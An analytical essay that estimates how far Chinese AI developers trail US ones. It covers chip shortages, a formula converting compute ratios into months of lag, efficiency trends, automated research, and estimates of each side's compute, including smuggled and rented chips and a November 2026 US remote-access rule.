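DeepSeek's finances are weaker evidence for this argument than they first appear. The Information reported that the company had revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its total for 2025. The seven-month figure is about 1.4% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

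But DeepSeek earns little partly by choice. It gives its models away, and ChinaTalk reported that the company had considered closing its consumer products because Liang had so little interest in them. DeepSeek can also raise money without many customers. Its first outside funding round brought in 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang himself, according to The Low Down.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

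Liang has named chips as the main obstacle since at least July 2024. In an interview that month, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Liang also thought that Chinese developers were less efficient than their US rivals at the time. He estimated that the best of them needed twice as much compute because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data, or four times as much in total for the same result. If US developers also had five times as much compute, their advantage in effective compute would have been 20 to one. The estimate is probably out of date, because DeepSeek was working to close the efficiency gap and released V3 five months later.

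Two years later, Liang still blamed the shortage of compute. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang quoted minutes of the investor meeting in which Liang said the biggest gap with the US "lies in resources". Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reported that Liang put China six to 18 months behind and said the main reason was computing power, not talent.

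The leaked remarks call for some caution. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, described similar comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang. A founder asking for money also has a reason to say that his company lacks only resources. Still, the remarks fit what Liang said in 2024, when he had no plans to raise money.

ChinaTalk's account of the minutes suggests that DeepSeek's shortage is less severe than some of its competitors'. Liang reportedly said that those competitors needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

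DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, lists three weaknesses compared with leading closed models. The model knew less about the world because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute, and the company planned to close this gap by scaling up pretraining. It planned to address the other two weaknesses, long answers and weaker performance on complex tasks, by improving its methods.

Other Chinese developers were similarly cautious at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted in Beijing on January 10, 2026 (covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Lin gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, warned that the gap might be growing despite strong Chinese open-weight releases.

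Chinese companies may stress the shortage to win government support or access to foreign chips. But they also want to impress customers and investors, and Tang gave his warning in the same month Z.ai listed its shares. Lin also saw some benefit in having fewer chips. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports him as saying that the constraint forces Chinese teams to optimize their algorithms and infrastructure in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

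### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic made a more openly political version of the case in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures:

| | US policy | Gap in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation, the practice of training on a stronger model's outputs | US models lead by 12–24 months, and the lead is growing |
| Second scenario | No new action, or looser controls | Chinese models are only a few months behind |

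Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting others in foreign data centers and distilling US models. It therefore doesn't expect the existing compute gap alone to hold China back, but thinks the gap would have its full effect if the US government closed off those routes.

Anthropic's main reply to the efficiency case is that better algorithms depend on compute, because developers find them through experiments. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". It expects the leader's advantage to grow faster as AI models do more of the research. It also says US developers have more revenue and capital to buy the next generation of chips, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

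Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones and the policies it recommends would hinder Chinese developers. Chinese developers' own statements support its claim that they are short of chips, but its forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead is harder to assess because it gives no calculation. The forecast also depends on how much smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation have helped Chinese developers, compared with their own improvements in efficiency.

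Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objected in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the essay reduces many possible futures to two and assumes that transformative AI will arrive by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027. Ding also argued that new technologies take decades to spread through economies and armies, so a lead of a year or two in the best models may matter less than Anthropic thinks.

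### Do chip controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics of the controls say the restrictions encourage China to build its own chip industry, which could eventually remove the US advantage in compute. Nvidia, which would gain from selling more chips to China, has made this argument. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argued in an interview with AI Proem that the controls had pushed China to improve chips, manufacturing tools, memory, software and cloud services together. In The Star's *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face* (2026), a leading Huawei scientist said that each side had to build its own complete supply chain to survive.

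Liang's remarks to investors offer some support for this objection. He reportedly said DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to help build a domestic hardware industry. Such orders give Huawei money and experience it might not get if Chinese developers could freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before the restrictions. It also says China still can't make the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, or enough high-bandwidth memory.

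The early start doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, because they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. But selling China more US chips might not slow its efforts to develop its own much, since Beijing has reportedly barred companies from buying even the weaker H20.

For now, domestic chips relieve only part of the shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, found that developers still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips through partners abroad. Adapting models to Chinese chips also took extra engineering work. Huawei had introduced a system that links 8,192 chips to compensate for their individual weakness. The account describes this as an expensive but workable way to speed up training that does much less to lower the cost of serving users.

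Both sides of this dispute accept that the value of the controls depends on timing. AI Futures Project thinks China could make its own chips in significant numbers in the early 2030s if the US enforces its controls poorly, but that strict controls that also cover chipmaking equipment might delay this until the late 2030s. The group expects the crucial advances in AI in 2027 and 2028, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if they came in the 2030s. ChinAI's Ding thinks AI may take at least a decade to change the balance of power. In that case, he argues, the controls would bring less benefit, and the risk of speeding up China's chip industry would matter more.

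## How a difference in compute turns into months of lag

Forecasts of the lag vary widely, and few include a calculation. The simplest model for converting a compute shortage into months of lag uses only the compute ratio and the growth rate of effective compute.

### The simplest model

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g every year, and the follower always has R times less compute but uses it equally efficiently. The follower then has as much effective compute as the leader had when the leader was R times smaller. The lag, in years, is the time the leader took to grow R-fold:

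g^lag = R, so lag = ln R / ln g

If g = 10 and R = 100, the leader's effective compute grows a hundredfold in two years, so the follower is two years behind. A more realistic growth factor is 12, which is the growth if physical compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Compute ratio (R) | Lag at g = 12 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months |
| 5 | 7.8 months |
| 6 | 8.7 months |
| 10 | 11.1 months |
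| 12 | 12 months |
| 20 | 14.5 months |

Each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds 3.3 months to the follower's lag. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and doubles it, for example by renting chips abroad, cuts its lag from 11 months to about eight. Becoming twice as efficient as the leader has the same effect. To catch up fully, the follower would need to be ten times as efficient as the leader, using methods the leader couldn't copy.

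The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does, even though the absolute gap in chips keeps growing. A rising ratio lengthens the lag. For example, if the follower's effective compute grows eightfold a year while the leader's grows twelvefold, a ratio of ten becomes 15 after one year and the backward-looking lag rises to 13 months. Each further year at those rates adds about two months.

Slower growth on both sides also lengthens the lag. If g falls from 12 to 6, a follower at a ten-to-one disadvantage needs 15 months instead of 11 to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking lag rises as soon as growth slows, while the backward-looking lag rises to the same level over the following 15 months. Faster growth shortens both lags but doesn't narrow the capability gap, which depends only on R.

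### Current growth rates

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November. Developers' total compute has grown at a broadly similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance every year. The computing power of new AI chips across the industry is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year.

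Fourfold growth in physical compute is therefore a reasonable assumption, perhaps a slightly cautious one. With fivefold growth and the same threefold gain in efficiency, g is 15 and a ten-to-one difference in compute produces a lag of ten months.

This pace may not last. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a company needs to plan and build its computing capacity. On that estimate, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. If physical compute only doubled each year, g would fall to 6, which gives the 15-month lag above. But training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for a while if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

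The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a rough check on the formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on Epoch AI's work to estimate that a model's ECI score rises about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72). A tenfold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about 15 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 15-point rise takes about 13 months, close to the 11 months the formula gives.

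The check is weaker than it looks because the 6.5-point figure can't hold for every kind of model. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, which at 6.5 points per e-fold of effective compute would mean effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, less than physical compute alone grew. Scores haven't risen steadily either, since Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

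Published estimates of the compute ratio and the lag also fit the formula, but only loosely. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the US lead at six to nine months and US compute at roughly seven times China's. A nine-month lead would mean an annual growth factor of about 13, and a six-month lead would mean 49. Such a wide range is plausible mainly because nobody knows how fast efficiency improves.

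### How fast efficiency improves

The standard estimate for years came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. Its 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. It covered only pretraining and ended before reasoning models appeared. Most newer estimates are higher:

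| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Coverage | Lag at R = 10 if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | Pretraining | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | Mostly pretraining | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess, 2026 | 10× | All training | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60× | Reaching capabilities that already exist | 5 months |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold gains, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. That range is very wide, but the lag varies less because it depends on the logarithm of the gains. With a ten-to-one difference in compute, twofold gains imply a lag of 12 months and fiftyfold gains imply five.

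Researchers usually estimate these rates by picking a capability level and tracking the least compute any model has used to reach it. Few developers disclose their compute, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A trend line through those two models alone would show efficiency improving fivefold every month, or about 244 million-fold a year. More complex statistical models avoid such results, but they typically assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

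Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months: the eight-month pretraining estimate, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a figure of about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last is based on the price of running models and doesn't measure training efficiency. That price has fallen five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

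For a follower, the most relevant rate may be how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls once someone has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, estimates this rate. At 60× per year, a developer with a tenth of the compute the leader originally used could match the leader's old model in less than seven months without buying more chips. But this catch-up can include distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed to copy a capability without helping anyone go beyond the best existing model. Part of the catch-up rate may therefore be available only to followers.

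Better data may matter more than better algorithms. DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, and efficiency gains of tenfold a year would compound to a factor of about a million in that time. Epoch AI doubts that differences in design can explain so much and suspects that most of the gain comes from cleaner, better chosen and artificially generated training data. A US developer can keep its datasets secret from Chinese rivals more easily than a general technique, but those rivals can get some of the datasets' value by training on its model's answers.

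### Total chips and training runs

R should compare the compute each side puts into its best model, which national totals measure poorly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Companies also divide their compute differently. Final training runs take 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If a Chinese developer had a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute but divided it as MiniMax does, its training run would be about 4.3 times smaller than OpenAI's, and the formula would give a lag of seven months instead of 11. But the developer's efficiency would later improve more slowly, because it would have less compute left for experiments.

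Comparing the largest training runs can mislead, because the biggest run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. It found that the US lead in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the ratio of total compute had changed little by early 2026.

### Unequal efficiency and the spread of ideas

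The formula can be far off for a single pair of models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The formula predicts a lag of 11 months for that difference, but R1 scored between o1-mini and o1 on the index, which puts it only one to four months behind.

DeepSeek's efficient design explains part of the difference. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was longer than the gap between release dates. The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas reasoning models brought a sudden jump that competitors could reproduce with fairly little compute.

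A follower with a tenth of its rival's compute would have to keep a tenfold efficiency lead to stay level permanently. If efficiency triples every year, that lead equals 25 months of progress, so the follower would have to keep its methods secret from its rival for about two years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, 12 months would be enough. Either is hard to imagine for companies that publish their methods and models as freely as DeepSeek does.

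The lag grows if Chinese developers are late to learn American methods. Suppose a Chinese developer learns each method six months late, while efficiency triples every year. Its methods are then 1.7 times less efficient, and its lag at a tenfold compute disadvantage rises from 11 months to almost 14. Some delay is unavoidable, because a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need to train a model with it. Epoch AI uses a three-month delay as an example.

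Chinese developers could instead find new methods faster than their rivals. One argument is that compute-poor developers have more reason to try risky ideas, because compute-rich developers lose much more when an experiment on a huge training run fails. But OpenAI and Google produced most of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models. US companies also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI concluded that compute-poor developers were unlikely to innovate faster and that copying alone wouldn't offset a tenfold compute gap.

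### When efficiency depends on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training LSTM and transformer models at a range of small sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, older and newer versions of the transformer improved with scale at almost the same rate, so several well-known refinements to it saved a roughly fixed proportion of compute.

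The study also examined the change from Kaplan scaling, an early rule for dividing compute between model size and data, to the better Chinchilla rule. This change too saved more compute at larger scales. Together, the two changes made up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gain that the study could account for by 2023. The total gain was 3,360-fold at the frontier, but may have been only about twentyfold for a developer limited to 10^16 operations, a tiny budget.

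This would hurt a follower, because some of what looks like yearly progress in efficiency would really be a reward for buying more chips. Suppose each 1% increase in compute raises efficiency by s%. A gap of R in chips then becomes a gap of R^(1+s) in effective compute:

lag = (1 + s) · ln R / ln g

Here g is still the leader's measured growth in effective compute, including the gains it gets from scale. Take a compute ratio of ten, physical compute that quadruples each year and measured efficiency that triples:

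| Part of the efficiency gain that comes from scale | s | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 months |
| Half, in logarithms | 0.40 | 16 months |
| All | 0.79 | 20 months |

In the last row, the passage of time alone doesn't help the follower. It has to increase its own compute tenfold to match the leader's current model, which takes 20 months if its compute grows fourfold a year.

Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. Either much of the recent progress doesn't depend on scale, or Chinese developers have had enough other help to offset the effect. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. The scaling experiments used transformers of at most 29 million parameters, and the projection to 2023 budgets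 extrapolates to many thousands of times their compute. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

Scale can also affect which ideas a developer discovers. A method that looks ordinary in a small test may be excellent in a large one, so a developer with little compute might discard it.

### What more compute does for research speed

So far, both sides have improved their methods at the same speed. That becomes less likely as AI systems do more of the research, because a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

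Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published an estimate of the effect. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US compute advantage over China at nine to one, but a leading US lab's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. With equally capable models, that 3.5-fold edge might make research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the edge because researchers can't split their work perfectly into parallel tasks. If speed follows a power law, the two numbers imply this exponent:

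speed ratio = (compute ratio)^α, with α = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Research speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of compute. Doubling compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and ten times the compute makes it 3.3 times as fast. Parrack offers 1.9 only as a rough figure, and the power law extrapolates from it.

A lasting difference in research speed would break the rule that a constant compute ratio gives a constant lag. Suppose a US lab has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese lab, and both have been growing twelvefold a year in effective compute. The US lab then starts to do 1.9 years' worth of efficiency research every year, so its efficiency grows eightfold instead of threefold. If none of its ideas leak, the position changes as follows:

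| | At the start | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of effective compute | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| Backward-looking lag | 6 months | 8 months |
| Forward-looking lag | 6 months | 11 months |

As usual when a leader pulls away, the change shows up first in the forward-looking lag.

If the Chinese lab could instead copy every idea immediately, both labs would progress faster and the lag would fall to about four months. Automated research therefore makes secrecy much more valuable to the leader. Parrack similarly warns that the American lead means little if China can steal model weights or copy algorithmic secrets.

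Parrack mainly argues that the US could slow down for the sake of safety without falling behind China. If both labs had equally capable models, the US lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed using 29% of its compute. Using 57%, it would have twice the Chinese lab's research compute and move about 1.4 times as fast.

### The case that automation will make compute matter more

Developers still need skilled people, which limits how much an advantage in chips helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Once AI systems can do the researchers' work, a developer can get more research labor by buying chips. China's large supply of engineers would then be less of an advantage.

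Companies have already begun this substitution. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Also in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, interprets the letter as a claim that full automation of AI R&D is close.

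Parrack's figure may also understate the leader's gain, because it assumes both sides use equally good models. A US lab can use its best unreleased model for research while its Chinese counterpart uses a weaker one.

Some forecasters expect these effects soon. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that an "intelligence explosion" would be delayed by about a year if developers could use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027. In their example, a developer without a cap uses 64%. Since they expect a cut of more than three quarters to cause only about a year's delay, they seem to think rapid automated progress is close.

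### The case that the effects will come gradually

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Epoch AI reports on its *AI software progress* page that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress toward full automation but were less sure what would follow from it.

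Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much model improvements would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They assumed that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%. Since a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

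At 9%, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, until the total gain levels off at 2.4%. The feedback amplifies every improvement, including those from extra chips, but it doesn't sustain itself. A developer with more compute would pull ahead faster than before, but it wouldn't suddenly leave everyone behind.

The margin is thin, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. They assumed that efficiency triples each year. If it improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the current 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assumed, given the surge in OpenAI's use of coding models, and that would raise the threshold.

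Even a fully automated lab might struggle to use all its researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. Whether progress accelerates depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the number that can usefully work at once. If that number rises slowly, a lab with ten times as many AI researchers would gain little from most of them, and Parrack's exponent would be too high.

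Compute for experiments could limit AI progress more than labor does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that it does, which ties the pace of progress to the growth of compute and rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale would have a similar effect, since even automated researchers would need bigger training runs to get them. Either limit would reduce how much automated research speeds up progress, but wouldn't help China catch up.

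## How much computing power each side has

In the simplest model, the compute ratio determines the length of the lag, but outsiders can only estimate that ratio. Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, and anyone who buys smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them.

Pilz and Khan estimated the compute held by the five largest AI developers in the US and the five largest in China in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Institute for Progress, December 2026). They measured compute in B300 equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300 chips that would provide the same processing throughput. The US developers averaged 1.37 million each and the Chinese developers 130,000, a ratio of about ten to one, with an 80% interval of six to 18.

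The Chinese average hides large differences between companies. ByteDance's AI division, Seed, has more than half of the five developers' total:

| | B300 equivalents | US average divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 3.9 |
| Average of the five Chinese developers | 130,000 | 10.5 |
| Average without ByteDance | 75,000 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 39 |

With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the lag formula puts ByteDance less than seven months behind and DeepSeek almost 18 months behind. DeepSeek estimated that it was only three to six months behind on reasoning, so either its methods are unusually efficient, it has had other help, or its estimate is too generous.

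ByteDance's ratio of 3.9 may also explain why Parrack put a leading US lab's advantage at only about 3.5 to one, far below his national figure.

### Why the ratio depends on what one counts

Pilz and Khan's ratio ranges from about six to 11, depending on the measure:

| What they counted | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|
| Processing throughput of chips installed in each country | 11 |
| Processing throughput, average of the top five developers | 10 |
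| Processing throughput by the user's home country | 8.1 |
| Memory bandwidth, top five developers | 6.2 |

The count of installed chips leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up about a third of the compute they can use. Including them raises the Chinese total by half, which alone would lower the ratio of US to Chinese compute from 11 to about 7. But US companies also use chips abroad, and if those add about a tenth to the US total, the ratio is about 8.1.

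Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read and write stored data. It often limits inference, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token it generates. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but has only twice the bandwidth. A Chinese developer may therefore be closer to its US rivals in serving users, or in generating answers for reinforcement learning, than in pretraining.

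Other estimates differ even for similar periods. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of the AI compute sold or produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The ratio is about 14, but it excludes smuggled and rented chips.

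### How analysts estimate compute

Analysts usually estimate China's computing power by adding up the chips from each supply route. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled, made at home or can use remotely, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's performance figures imply that a B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s, so ChinaTalk's total for the whole country is about 820,000 B300 equivalents. Pilz and Khan's estimate for their five developers combined, about 650,000, is at least compatible with that total.

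Analysts have better records for US developers, though OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Where possible, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* starts from the electrical capacity that developers disclose, which limits how many chips they can run. It fills the gaps with financial filings, outside analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large data centers.

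The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are the weakest, because no official record covers either. Dividing a national total among companies adds another guess. ByteDance also needs chips for its apps, which may leave fewer for Seed. If Seed had 200,000 B300 equivalents instead of 350,000, the Chinese average would fall to 100,000 and the ratio would rise to about 14.

Converting chips into a common unit also somewhat overstates China's computing power, because the conversion uses each chip's theoretical speed. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips deliver a smaller share of that speed in practice.

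### Chips made in China

Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million it expects from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's 2026 production would equal only 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across the range of Epoch AI's estimates.

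The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese companies make too little of it, so Huawei has had to use several kinds of memory:

| Chip | Production in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled |
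| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips thus depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year.

Processors seem to be less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Ascend production needs at most 20,000 wafers a month.

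Epoch AI thinks Huawei's production of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone. By then Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM and get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China produced in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's production.

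Huawei plans to quadruple per-chip performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. US export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so most of this gain has to come from putting more or larger pieces of silicon into each package. Both approaches make defects more costly. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuitry vertically, but the first Ascend chip to use that method isn't due until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

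The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly put Huawei's production of computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projected that the share would keep falling.

Comparing only Huawei with Nvidia understates both Chinese production and US supply. In China, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also delivered sizeable numbers of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. In the US, Google and Amazon design their own chips. Google's have the combined computing power of almost 4 million H100s, more than four times that of Huawei's production for 2026.

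Chinese data centers that use domestic chips are still fairly small by US standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### Licensed sales of Nvidia chips

Until recently, Chinese companies bought most of their AI chips legally from Nvidia. In 2024 Nvidia delivered about a million chips to China, while Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. After the US tightened export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Nvidia's official exports to China paused, and Huawei overtook it as the country's largest source of new computing power.

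The US decision to allow H200 sales could have reversed this. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the new licensing rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this implies China could make only about 250,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is more than three times as high, partly because it includes chips with foreign memory. The fourfold estimate is therefore probably too high.

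Few of those chips had arrived by mid-2026, although US officials had approved hundreds of thousands. Licensed sales could still add a lot to China's compute if both governments allow them.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Its range for the smuggled total is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

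Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips had gone missing or reached China illegally, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and increased it to allow for unreported cases. Second, it estimated the size of the black market from investigative reporters' accounts of the number of sellers and the size of their deals. The overlap between the two results is reassuring, but both depend on a small and probably unrepresentative set of known cases.

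Trade records provide some separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons.

### Rented chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent Nvidia's best chips in a data center in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. This was legal because US export rules covered the movement of chips, not their remote use. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export. The bureau confirmed this in 2014.

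King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could increase China's compute by more than 60%. Rented chips would then make up about 38% of the total, close to Pilz and Khan's estimate of a third.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A US government rule to restrict such rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau normally writes its own.

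The rule still regulates chips rather than rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if all of the following apply:

- The supplier knows that a data center will use the chips.
- The data center provides a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
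- That amount exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it processes.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or about 220 B300s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would be almost three times the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several connected sites, because the rule adds up "linked data centers" that share resources. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

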